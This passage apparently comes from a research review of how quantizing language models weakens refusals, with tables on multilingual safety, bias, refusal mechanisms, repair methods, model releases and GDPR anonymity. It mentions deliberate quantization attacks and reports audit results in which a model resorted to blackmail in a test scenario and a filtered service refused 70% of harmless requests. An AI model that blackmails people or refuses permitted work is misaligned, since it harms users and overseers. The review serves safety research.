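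Calibration text can still have a large effect on a model. Twagirayezu and Mitra quantized their models again with 4-bit GPTQ, calibrating on medical exam questions instead of encyclopedia text. Llama-3.1-8B's score on that exam fell from 53.1% to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, even though the calibration questions came from the exam's own training set. They did not repeat the test of harmful requests on these copies. A direct test of the explanation would be to quantize one model several times, with and without refusals in the calibration text, and count the harmful answers from each copy.

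### Requests in Korean and Arabic

Most safety tests use English. Al Hakim and colleagues also ran tests in Korean and Arabic with MultiJail, a benchmark with the same harmful requests in several languages. They tested three models, and another language model classified each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid. The table shows the share of safe answers.

| Model | Format | English | Korean | Arabic |
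|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Full precision | 92.9% | 50.9% | 57.1% |
| | AWQ | 93.7% | 45.3% | 56.0% |
| | GPTQ | 93.4% | 43.9% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full precision | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| | AWQ | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| | GPTQ | 78.7% | 6.9% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full precision | 87.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| | AWQ | 87.7% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| | GPTQ | 87.0% | 74.5% | 72.3% |

In English, 4-bit quantization lowered the share by at most 4.6 points and sometimes raised it slightly. In Korean and Arabic, it lowered the share in every case, by as much as 16.5 points. Testing a 4-bit model only in English can therefore miss a loss that affects users of other languages. Apart from the broken Gemma copy, the 8-bit methods lowered the share by at most 5.4 points in any language.

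Part of the fall in safe answers may again reflect incoherence, because invalid answers, which are neither safe nor unsafe, also lower the share of safe ones. This is plausible because quantization can hurt general ability more in languages other than English. The gap between languages at full precision is also larger than any effect of quantization. Unquantized Llama gave safe answers to 83% of English requests but only 15% of Korean ones.

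### Bias and truthfulness

Tests of social bias show smaller changes with no consistent direction. CrowS-Pairs gives a model pairs of sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype, and measures how often the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. An unbiased model would score 50%.

| Model | Full precision | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 60.9% | 62.6% | 60.7% |
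| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.1% | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0% | 61.9% | 61.6% |

Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that quantization consistently reduces fairness. Their combined scores support this for Gemma and Llama, but many of the quantized Qwen models scored better than the original. One of the larger declines is also hard to interpret. AWQ lowered Gemma's score from 0.487 to 0.412 on a test of whether a model recognizes toxic comments about different groups equally well. The original Gemma already did no better than guessing, so the test provided little evidence about its bias.

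Agnihotri and colleagues also list bias among the properties that can degrade. On BBQ, a question-answering test of stereotypes, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 42% to 39% in INT4 but rose to 44% with AWQ. With 300 questions, the standard error is about 4 points, so neither change is evidence of an effect.

Truthfulness scores were similarly stable in their tests. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, Qwen3-4B scored 51.5% at full precision and 51.9% in INT4. The smaller model's score rose from 45.9% to 48.8%, but its INT4 version often couldn't write a coherent answer, so these multiple-choice scores don't show that a quantized model's written answers are as truthful as the original model's.

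### Formats and models with little change

Quantization to 8 bits rarely had a measurable effect on refusals. Kadadekar found that the refusal rate, as scored by the judge, changed by no more than 2.7 points in any GGUF file from Q8_0 down to Q4_K_M, although one of the six Q4_K_M files failed the study's broader safety checks. These files are much better evidence than the AWQ and GPTQ copies of how small models behave when people run them in llama.cpp.

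Some earlier studies found that quantization had no effect or was beneficial. As Al Hakim and colleagues summarize these studies, Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that Llama 2 models kept or even improved their fairness at 4 bits. Kumar and colleagues found that moderate quantization may make a model harder to manipulate into answering, while excessive quantization makes it easier.

*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) found that several small models refused harmful requests about as often after 4-bit quantization as before. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful request before and after quantization. Granite-4.1-3B's refusal rate rose from 90% to 100%, and Gemma-2-2B's fell from 90% to 80%. But all these rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests that the test used as few as ten prompts. A model that refuses only 75% of harmful requests would refuse ten out of ten about 6% of the time.

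The result for Qwen2.5-1.5B also conflicts with Banterhearts' *Deployment safety notice* for one of Kadadekar's GPTQ copies, which reports that the same model's refusal rate fell from 99% to 47%. Ten prompts would be enough to detect a drop that large, so the two copies probably behave differently, whether because of the quantization method, the calibration text or the software. Two files with the same model name and number of bits can therefore need separate safety tests.

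Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion weights. A more recent result comes from Beam's developer, whose *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the share of harmful requests that each version of the model refused or redirected, and the share of harmless requests that it answered.

| Version of Beam | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
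|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 88.9% | 81.5% |
| FP8 | 89.7% | 81.6% |
| NVFP4 | 88.5% | 82.1% |

The compressed versions answered about as many harmless requests as the original, so they did not maintain their refusal rates by refusing more requests of every kind. The refusal rate for harmful requests combines all the developer's categories, so a gain in one category could hide a loss in another. The developer also has an interest in showing that its compressed versions are safe. Still, the result shows that 4-bit storage need not reduce refusals overall, at least when the developer chooses the format and tests the files it releases.

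All of these tests measure accidental damage, but researchers have shown that people can deliberately use quantization to cause harmful behaviour that the full-precision model does not show.

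## Why refusals change, and ways to preserve them

Unlike these deliberate attacks, accidental losses of refusals have no obvious cause. In Kadadekar's audit, the refusal direction hardly changed even in copies that had lost most of their refusals.

### What an unchanged direction can hide

To find the refusal direction, researchers average a model's internal values over harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this with 128 requests of each kind, at every layer and at several token positions. They then picked the direction that best controlled refusal. Removing it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

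A single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct tested. This direction came from the same layer and token position as in the original model in all four quantized copies (8-bit and AWQ), but from a different layer or token position in four of the five pruned copies.

Chhabra and Khalili link this movement to a loss of safety, but one of their results conflicts with that link. Attacks that add a disruptive string of text to the request succeeded 1% of the time on the original Llama 3 model, 4% on a pruned copy whose direction had moved, and 13% on a pruned copy whose direction had not. The first pruned copy was calibrated on harmful requests with refusals and the second on ordinary instructions, and the same choice of text made a similar difference in Llama 2. Calibration text may therefore matter more than where the direction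 comes from, at least for pruning.

Refusals can become less frequent even when the direction is stable, because cosine similarity measures only the angle between two directions. Suppose the averages for harmful and harmless requests are 10 units apart, and the model refuses any request more than 5 units from the harmless average toward the harmful one. If quantization shrinks distances from the harmless average by 40% and the threshold stays at 5, the cosine similarity is still 1, but a request that was at 7 moves to 4.2 and gets an answer. Quantization could also change the later layers that turn this signal into a refusal.

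### Recognizing danger without refusing

A quantized model might still recognize a harmful request but act on that recognition less often. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) looked for this in six models by examining each model's internal state just before the first word of its answer. For each layer, they used the Jacobian lens to list the 100 tokens that the model was most ready to use later. They then counted how many of these tokens concerned danger or refusal and how many concerned complying.

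The comparison used 313 harmful requests and 320 harmless ones that sound dangerous. The danger score is the probability that a random harmful request produces more danger words than a random harmless one, so 0.5 means the model doesn't distinguish them. The compliance score is calculated the same way for compliance words. The arrows show the change from bf16 to NF4.

| Model | Danger score | Compliance score | Harmful requests refused | Harmful answers |
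|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 0.597 → 0.644 | 38.3% → 40.3% | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 0.497 → 0.545 | 70.6% → 72.8% | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 0.242 → 0.280 | 75.4% → 78.9% | 6.7% → 5.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | 0.662 → 0.675 | 95.8% → 96.2% | 2.2% → 2.2% |

Recognition mostly survived, but the compliance score rose in the three Qwen models. Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that growing compliance on dangerous prompts is the main vulnerability of quantized models. Their behavioural results don't support this, because at 4 bits none of the six models refused less often or gave more harmful answers. Compliance words may also be a poor sign of compliance. Gemma scores high although it refuses nearly all harmful prompts, probably because its polite refusals offer other help.

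The explanation could still hold for copies that do lose refusals. Even without quantization, Qwen3-1.7B distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones well but still gave harmful answers to a fifth of the harmful requests. A better test would repeat the measurements on a copy that lost many of its refusals, such as Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama-3.2-1B.

### Small changes to the weights

Safety training usually makes small changes to the weights, so rounding might undo them, as it sometimes undoes unlearning. Prosvirnin and colleagues' results for a version of Qwen3-4B whose weights had been edited to remove its refusals offer some support. NF4 quantization raised the model's danger score from 0.593 to 0.679, as though rounding had reversed part of the edit. But its behaviour barely changed. It refused nothing before or after quantization, and its rate of harmful answers fell only from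 90.4% to 87.5%, which is within sampling error.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, compared quantization with random noise added to the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Change to the weights | Perplexity | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.28 | 10.7% |
| 4-bit rounding | 9.03 | 21.0% |
| Weak noise | 10.43 | 14.7% |
| Medium noise | 13.89 | 15.7% |
| Strong noise | 20.75 | 16.7% |

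Rounding reduced refusals more than noise did, even though noise damaged the model more. This is consistent with rounding undoing safety training in particular. If refusals were just more fragile than other abilities, noise should have reduced them at least as much. But the comparison is imperfect because the noise had the same typical size for every weight, while rounding errors grow with the largest weight in a block, so the two disturb different parts of the model.

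If rounding returned a chat model to its state before chat and safety training, its other traits from that state should return too. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) give figures in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* that allow a rough check. They rounded both the weights and the values passing between layers to 4 bits, which does more damage than rounding the weights alone.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | Multiple-choice safety score |
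|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.14 | 50.3 |
| Chat model | 7.23 | 62.6 |
| Chat model quantized with OSTQuant | 8.29 | 57.5 |
| Chat model quantized with round-to-nearest | 118.39 | 37.5 |

The OSTQuant copy's safety score moved toward the pretrained model's, but its perplexity moved away from the pretrained model's. General damage would explain both changes. The round-to-nearest copy, which is badly broken, scored even lower on safety than the pretrained model.

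Kadadekar's results are also hard to explain by the size of the rounding steps alone. A 3-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B kept far more refusals than two 4-bit copies.

### Where refusal is stored

If refusal depended on a small group of weights, rounding errors there could remove it without much effect on anything else. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, searched for such a group by copying weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They used two such pairs of models, each model having 7 or 8 billion weights. The table shows the results for the Qwen-based pair on 100 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, which they had selected because the safety-trained model refused them and the other model complied. MLP layers are the parts of the network that process each token separately, between the attention layers.

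| Weights copied | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the network | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the network | 44 | 7 |
| MLP weights in layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |

The MLP weights restored far more refusals than the attention weights did. However, a model of this design has about seven times as many MLP weights as attention weights, so the result doesn't show that refusal is unusually concentrated in the MLP weights.

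Zong and colleagues also divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added them one at a time, always choosing the block that restored the most refusals. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches, across two model pairs and three sets of requests. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a tie-breaking rule based on other safe answers decided two of the searches. In one, no single block restored any refusals, and in the other, five blocks tied. In the larger test, layers 8–11 restored more refusals than any other single block, but only 13 of 100.

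The blocks also interact. In the larger test, six of the seven blocks restored 64 refusals, and adding the seventh reduced the total to 61. The effect of a rounding error in one block could therefore depend on errors in the others. The study did not include quantization, so it doesn't show whether damage to these layers causes the losses.

Repair experiments suggest that safety depends on a large group of weights. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that retraining the 20% of weights they ranked most important to safety reduced a 4-bit model's rate of harmful answers from 42.2% to 13.9%. Reaching 1.8% required retraining 60% of the weights.

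### A narrow lead at the first token

A refusal often starts with a stock phrase such as "I can't". If "I" is only slightly more probable than "Sure" as the first word, rounding could reverse their order, as it did with tokens in the planted secrets. The rest of the answer would then probably follow from "Sure". This could happen even if the refusal direction looks almost unchanged.

There is indirect evidence that some refusals are only slightly more probable than harmful answers, even at full precision. In Chen and colleagues' basic test, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 0.3% of requests. When they varied the sampling settings, the rate was between 18% and 30%. Part of this rise may come from selecting among several answers to each request.

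By these figures, AWQ also does less harm than the reported increase implies. Chen and colleagues describe a rise from 0.3% to 42.4% after 4-bit quantization, but the 42.4% comes from the test with varied settings. The original model scored 25.1% with the same settings, so the rise is 17 points. Across all six settings, the rise ranged from 5 to 17 points.

Kadadekar's audit counts against this explanation, because uncertainty about the first token did not distinguish the copies that lost refusals from those that kept them. But average uncertainty does not measure how much more likely a refusal is than a compliant answer. A direct test would measure that margin for each request before and after quantization, and check whether the requests with the smallest margins are the ones that change.

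### Four ways to preserve refusals

Developers can try to protect refusals without knowing which explanation is right. They can train the original model to tolerate changes to its weights, change the quantization method, or repair the quantized copy.

| Remedy | Models tested | Extra work | Cost when the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss during quantization | Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2 and Mistral, 7 to 13 billion weights | 26 minutes instead of 22 on one A100 chip, for Llama-2-7B | No extra memory or delay |
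| Critical weights at 16 bits | Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Measuring how sensitive each weight is | About 11.2 bits per weight |
| Q-resafe, repair afterwards | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B | 1.2 GPU-hours, for Llama-2-7B | 3.5 GB, compared with 2.8 GB for two other 4-bit methods |
| Safety training that tolerates weight changes | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B | 13% on top of a short round of safety training | No extra memory or delay |

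### A contrastive loss during quantization

Some quantization methods extend AWQ's scaling by multiplying a layer's weights by a matrix, and its inputs by the inverse of that matrix, to make the numbers easier to round. These methods usually choose the matrix that keeps the quantized model's outputs closest to the original's. Wee and colleagues instead minimize

D(chat, quantized) − α × D(pretrained, quantized),

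where D is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term pulls the quantized model toward the chat model, and the second pushes it away from the version before chat training. They set α to 0.75 and apply the second term only to the 500 tokens on which the chat and pretrained models differ most.

Suppose the only possible first words after a harmful request are "Sorry" and "Sure". The chat model gives "Sorry" a probability of 90%, and the pretrained model gives it 10%. A quantized copy that gives "Sorry" 60% has a loss of −0.19, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of −1.32, so minimizing the loss favors the copy that matches the chat model. But a copy that gives it 95% has a lower loss still, −1.76. In this example the loss keeps falling as the probability of "Sorry" approaches 100%, which contradicts Wee and colleagues' argument that the basic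 form of the loss, with α at 1, is lowest when the quantized model matches the chat model exactly. The same weakness may explain why two simpler versions of the loss ruined the model when α was 1, with perplexities above 69,000.

The method raised the safety score of 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B from 57.5 to 60.1, compared with 62.6 for the unquantized model. The gains were 0.8 points for Llama-2-7B and 0.3 for Qwen2-7B. Other settings of the method gave Llama-3.1-8B scores between 57.0 and 59.7, so part of the 2.6-point gain may come from choosing the setting that scored best on the same test.

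The score comes from multiple-choice questions rather than written answers. Wee and colleagues also tested resistance to harmful requests in Qwen2-7B and found that their method performed best of those compared. They calibrated it on 128 samples from Wikipedia, so it doesn't need a collection of harmful requests, though it needs the pretrained model as well as the chat model.

### Keeping critical weights at 16 bits

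Al Hakim and colleagues leave the weights that matter most for safety and fairness unrounded. Their safety score for a weight is

sensitivity on harmful requests − β × sensitivity on ordinary instructions.

Sensitivity is the squared gradient averaged over 128 examples. The gradient measures how much a small change in the weight changes the model's loss. With β at 1, a weight with gradients of 0.3 on harmful requests and 0.1 on ordinary instructions scores 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. If its gradient on ordinary instructions were 0.5, the score would be −0.16, and the weight would be more likely to be quantized. The method also adds a similar score for fairness, keeps the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and quantizes the rest with AWQ.

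Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits and rounding the rest to 4 bits takes an average of 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, not counting scales and a record of which weights are unrounded. An ordinary 8-bit copy is smaller and usually preserves refusals well. Scattering 16-bit weights among 4-bit ones could slow the model unless the software handles the mixture efficiently.

The table shows the share of safe answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

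| Version | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| AWQ | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| AWQ with critical weights protected | 90.3% | 66.1% | 89.1% |

Protecting weights from rounding can't by itself explain the last row, because leaving every weight unrounded gives the full-precision model, which is much less safe in Korean and Arabic than the protected model. Something else must have contributed, such as rounding only the remaining weights, or a difference in software or prompt format. The protected model also scored higher than the original on a test of helpful answers, so it did not simply refuse everything.

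Protecting fewer weights would save memory, and it made little difference on one test of harmful requests. The attack success rate was 7.3% with 60% of the weights protected, 7.0% with 40% and 6.7% with 20%, compared with 9.0% for ordinary AWQ. With 300 requests, all these differences are within sampling error. A comparison with protecting a random 60% of the weights would show how much the choice of weights matters.

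### Repair after quantization

Q-resafe retrains the quantized model to prefer the original model's answers:

1. The original and quantized models answer the same prompts, and the software labels the original's answer as the better one.
2. It ranks the weights by the size of weight × gradient and selects the top 60%. It repeats this ranking during training because the important weights can change.
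3. It trains a LoRA update that affects only the selected weights.
4. It rounds the update to the quantized format and adds it to the model.

The training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss for each pair of answers is

−log σ(β × [log(*p*/*p*₀) − log(*q*/*q*₀)]).

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the model being trained gives to the original model's answer and the quantized model's answer. Their values before training are *p*₀ and *q*₀, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss starts at 0.69. With β at 1, it falls to 0.22 if training doubles *p* and halves *q*. The method needs no human labels, but it assumes that the original model's answer is always better.

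The table shows the results for a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Share of weights updated | Harmful answers | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.2% | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |

The starting rate of 42.2% overstates the effect of rounding, because it matches the rate for a copy made with QLoRA, which also trains the model further on ordinary conversations. Such training can weaken refusals even without quantization. For copies made without further training, Q-resafe reduced harmful answers from 23.9% to 5.5% with NF4 and from 35.2% to 6.0% with FP4. Both reduced rates are still well above the original model's 0.3%.

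Chen and colleagues also compare Q-resafe with ordinary DPO, which achieved about the same safety but took 3.8 to 9.6 GPU-hours. Updating only selected weights explains only part of the time saved, since Q-resafe took 2.1 hours even when it updated every weight.

For AWQ, they used a different version of the method, which needs no retraining and keeps the critical weights at 16 bits. It brought the rate of harmful answers to within about 1 point of the original model's under each sampling setting. If it kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits, the paper's default, its storage requirement would be as high as that of Al Hakim and colleagues' method.

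### Safety training that tolerates weight changes

Liu and colleagues try to make refusals sturdier before anyone quantizes the model. They start with 100 steps of ordinary safety training. Then they add noise to one layer at a time, quantize one layer at a time, and select the layers where this weakens safety most. Finally, they refine those layers with zeroth-order optimization, which estimates how to change the weights by testing small random nudges:

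estimated gradient = [loss(weights + β*v*) − loss(weights − β*v*)] / (2β) × *v*,

where *v* is a random direction and β sets the size of the nudge. If the loss is 2.1 after a nudge in one direction and 1.9 after the opposite nudge, the software moves the weights in the second direction. Because it evaluates the model only at nudged weights, it favours settings where the surrounding weights are also safe. Rounding moves the model to one of those nearby points.

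The table shows the rate of harmful answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last column also rounds the values passing between layers.

| Training | Unquantized | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.7% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| After ordinary safety training | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% |
| After refining the selected layers | 7.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the ordinary safety training, which reduced the increase caused by 4-bit weights from 10.3 points to 2.3. The refinement reduced it only to 2.0. Liu and colleagues say that choosing sensitive layers makes the refinement stronger, but refining without selecting layers gave a lower rate at 4 bits (6.7%).

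The extra safety training also reduced the unquantized model's quality, raising its perplexity from 8.28 to 9.41, a larger increase than 4-bit quantization of the original caused. The refinement itself barely raised perplexity. This method requires the full-precision weights, but every quantized copy made afterwards could benefit.

### Memorized data in protected models

None of these four studies measured how its remedy affects memorized training data. A method that protects refusals by keeping the model closer to the original could also preserve private text that ordinary 4-bit rounding would disrupt. This risk is clearest when 60% of the weights stay at 16 bits. In the planted-record experiments, even the Q5_K_M copies leaked far more secrets than the AWQ copies.

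Q-resafe could also bring back memorized text through its training prompts. If the prompts resemble private records and the original model completes them with memorized text, the quantized model learns to prefer those completions. Using prompts unrelated to the private data should reduce this risk. Researchers could test both possibilities by planting records in a chat model, quantizing it with and without each remedy, and measuring both extraction and refusals.

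## Quantized models in use: release practice and legal duties

Most experiments on quantization start with a 16-bit model and round its weights. The developers of several of the largest open-weight models release the weights only in 4 bits, so the public has no 16-bit original. Any test of the released weights is therefore a test of a quantized model. Developers do not always publish such tests, and the tests are not always repeated after other people quantize the model again.

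### Models that developers release in 4 bits

These are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many groups of weights, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The experts make up most of the model, so rounding them alone saves most of the memory that rounding the whole model would save.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models released in quantized form, with 117 and 21 billion weights. OpenAI stores the experts in MXFP4, a format that uses 4 bits for each weight plus an 8-bit scale for each block of 32 weights, or 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight. Averaged over the whole file, the larger model takes about 4.5 bits per weight and the smaller about 5.3, which is consistent with the remaining weights taking 16 bits each. The larger model runs on a single 80 GB graphics card.

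Developers prepare a model for 4-bit weights with quantization-aware training. In the version that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, the optimizer adjusts a 32-bit copy of the weights, while the model computes with expert weights rounded to 4 bits and then converted to 8. During reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's good answers, the model generates those answers with the real 4-bit weights. Any refusal it learns at this stage should therefore already work at 4 bits.

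The effect on memorized text is less clear. DeepSeek adds the rounding after pretraining, when the model has already seen most of the text it could memorize. Sasi rounded finished models, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained low-precision models with rounding from the start, so neither experiment shows how much memorized text survives when rounding begins partway through training.

| Model | Released | Format of the experts | Safety tests on the model card | Memorization tests on the model card |
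|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | MXFP4 | Yes | None |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4-bit integers | None | None |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | MXFP4 | None | None |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | MXFP4 | None | None |

OpenAI's safety tests cover harmful requests, attempts to trick the model into answering them, and social bias. The results describe the default models, which have 4-bit experts, although the model card doesn't give the precision used for each test. Some of the harmful requests ask for personal data, and the larger model avoided unsafe answers to 99.6% of one set of these requests. This result doesn't show whether the model recites training text.

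Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* presents a trillion-weight model and reports all benchmark results from the 4-bit version, so users can expect the published scores to apply to the file they download. Moonshot AI calls the speed gain "lossless", but the model card includes no 16-bit scores for comparison.

In its V4 model card, DeepSeek (2026) describes screening personal information out of the training data but acknowledges that some may remain because of the amount of text. Screening reduces what the model can memorize, but finding out what it did memorize requires testing the finished model.

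Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Its model card, which VESSL reproduces for *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, gives results for reasoning, coding, agent tasks and vision. Beam's developer, by contrast, published refusal rates for each format it released, which is more useful to anyone choosing between formats.

### Copies that other people quantize

Kimi K2 Thinking had about 379,000 downloads in one month in early 2026, and its page linked to 13 quantized versions, some with much lower precision than the original release. One collection, ubergarm's *Kimi K2 Thinking GGUF*, ranges from a 544-gibibyte file at 4.55 bits per weight down to files of 388 gibibytes (about 3.2 bits per weight) and smaller.

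Quantized copies of open models are usually made to suit particular hardware. The 4-bit Kimi K3 doesn't fit on a single server with eight of NVIDIA's H200 chips, so QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores the experts in 2.5 bits to make it fit. Other copies keep 4 bits but change the format to suit particular chips. NVIDIA (2026) published an NVFP4 copy of Kimi K3 eighteen days after the original release. Two weeks later it published a similar copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a notice that another company had developed the model (NVIDIA, 2026).

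Changing from one 4-bit format to another can lose information, because the two formats have different levels. If the largest FP4 value in a group is 6, integer levels from −7 to 7 are spaced 0.857 apart after scaling. The FP4 values 0.5 and 1 then both become 0.857, and 1.5 and 2 both become 1.714. The developer's quantization-aware training doesn't protect against this loss, since it adapted the model to the first set of levels.

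People who make quantized copies mostly check capability. VESSL converted Kimi K3's experts from MXFP4 to 4-bit integers, with one scale for every 128 weights instead of every 32. The copy produced 18% more tokens per second than the original in the same hardware test.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | VESSL's copy | Difference | Two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 93.5 | 92.9 | −0.6 | 3.6 |
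| Questions about images | 81.6 | 80.3 | −1.3 | 1.9 |
| Long documents | 74.7 | 82.0 | +7.3 | 7.7 |
| Scientific programming | 58.7 | 56.9 | −1.8 | 5.8 |

All four differences are within sampling error, but tests this small could also miss a real loss of several points. VESSL warns that its test software differs from that used for the published scores, and that the gain on long documents shouldn't count as an improvement. VESSL reports no safety tests.

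Other copies show the same pattern. *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4* reports results on one general knowledge test, where Moonshot AI's own 4-bit release scored 89.62% and the converted file scored 89.05%. The documentation for *DeepSeek-V4-Pro · NVFP4-FP8 · MTP* describes its conversion as "not strictly lossless" but reports benchmark differences within the noise. Kadadekar's audit found that quality scores can stay stable even when a model refuses far fewer requests.

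The maker of a quantized copy may leave safety testing to its users. According to the card for one 4-bit copy of Kimi K2.6, which FriendliAI reposts, developers should perform safety testing before they deploy any application. A developer who relies only on the original model's safety results may have no evidence that the quantized copy is safe.

### One model name on different hosts

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which chooses the number format. DeepInfra's *Kimi K2 Thinking* lists the model at FP4 with a context window of 131,072 tokens, while Featherless' *Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) lists it at FP8 with 32,768. Moonshot AI, the model's developer, gives a window of 256,000. Featherless' *Kimi K3* (2026) lists FP8 and about 32,000 tokens for a model released in MXFP4 with a window of a million.

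More bits on such a listing don't necessarily mean a better model, because if the host started from the 4-bit release, FP8 can at best reproduce the same weights. The shorter text limit could matter more to users, especially for a model that writes tens of thousands of tokens while reasoning.

These labels also don't show whether the hosts' answers differ. Measuring that is difficult because hosts change more than the precision. For example, the independent *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot AI's own service and through another host, Together, which ran the official MXFP4 weights.

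| Result | Moonshot AI's service, with reasoning and a filter | Together, without either |
|---|---|---|
| Resorted to blackmail in a test scenario | 4% | 22% to 26% |
| Honesty score under pressure to lie | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Harmless requests refused | 70% | 4% |
| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 86.5% |

The differences are large, but they aren't evidence about quantization, because reasoning was on in one setup and off in the other, and only Moonshot AI's service filtered requests. Agarwal attributes the 70% refusal rate for harmless requests to that filter, which often returned an empty answer. The refusal figures in the audit's list of runs also differ from those in its results, so the last two rows need checking against the published logs.

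Unlike the model card, the audit provides safety results for the weights at their released precision. To isolate the effect of precision, a researcher would have to send each host the same requests, with the same template, reasoning setting and sampling settings, and no filter. Running the official weights locally would provide a baseline.

### When a model counts as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. If a company trains a model on customer emails and the model is anonymous, the company can use it without applying the GDPR to the model itself. The main guidance on this is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the data protection regulators of the EU's member states.

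The Board rejects the idea that a model is always anonymous because it contains only numbers. Personal information can remain in the weights in a form that someone can extract, so regulators must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model, including by statistical methods
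- that someone could obtain the data by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident

Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. How likely a means is to be used depends on the cost, the time and the technology available, and on who has access. A model that only employees can query may need less testing than one that anybody can download. But the Board also asks regulators to consider direct access to the weights and unintended disclosure, such as a leaked file. A filter on the model's answers reduces the risk from queries but does not stop someone who has the weights.

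The passages on anonymity do not mention quantization, but they call for documentation of the technical measures taken at every stage of a model's life, so a company could present quantization as one of them. It would need evidence that the measure works. If a bf16 copy still exists, the company would also have to explain why nobody is reasonably likely to obtain and use it.

A model that isn't anonymous can still be lawful, but the company needs a legal basis for using the data. If it relies on its legitimate interests, it must show that the interest is lawful and real, that the processing is necessary, and that the customers' rights don't outweigh the interest. Customers can also object to the processing. Kapelinski and Kreutz add that a model's ability to reproduce a person's data is relevant to the rights to access and erasure.

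### A model fine-tuned on customer emails

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model on emails from 50,000 customers, quantizes it to 4 bits and lets its support staff query it. The quantized model may still leak personal data from those emails. Kapelinski and Kreutz found that AWQ copies leaked far fewer planted secrets than the bf16 originals, but they describe AWQ as an additional control and "not a compliance mechanism".

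The Board suggests documenting, among other things, the ratio of training data to weights, but this would give this company little reassurance. Kapelinski and Kreutz's 6,575 training records contained at most 512 tokens each, or 3.4 million tokens in total. At 17 bits per token, enough to identify any token in a vocabulary of about 130,000, that is at most 57 million bits. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model with a billion weights can hold 3.6 billion bits, more than 60 times as much.

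The company therefore has to test the model. The Board lists several kinds of attack, including those in the table, and the tests are one way to apply that list to this case.

| Risk | Test on the 4-bit model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting training data | Prompt with the start of planted and real emails, sample repeatedly, and count near matches | Similar details in unseen emails |
| Extraction using the weights | Rank each planted secret among all its possible values | Random secrets never used in training |
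| Membership inference | Count the emails identified at a very low false-positive rate | Unseen emails from the same customers and period |
| Attribute inference | Supply some facts about a customer and have the model guess another | Guesses about customers not in the training data |

The company should test the exact file it deploys, in the software that will run it, and repeat the tests if it changes the format. It should also run the tests on the bf16 checkpoint, unless it deletes that copy. Using customer emails as calibration text would be a further use of personal data, so public text is the simpler choice.

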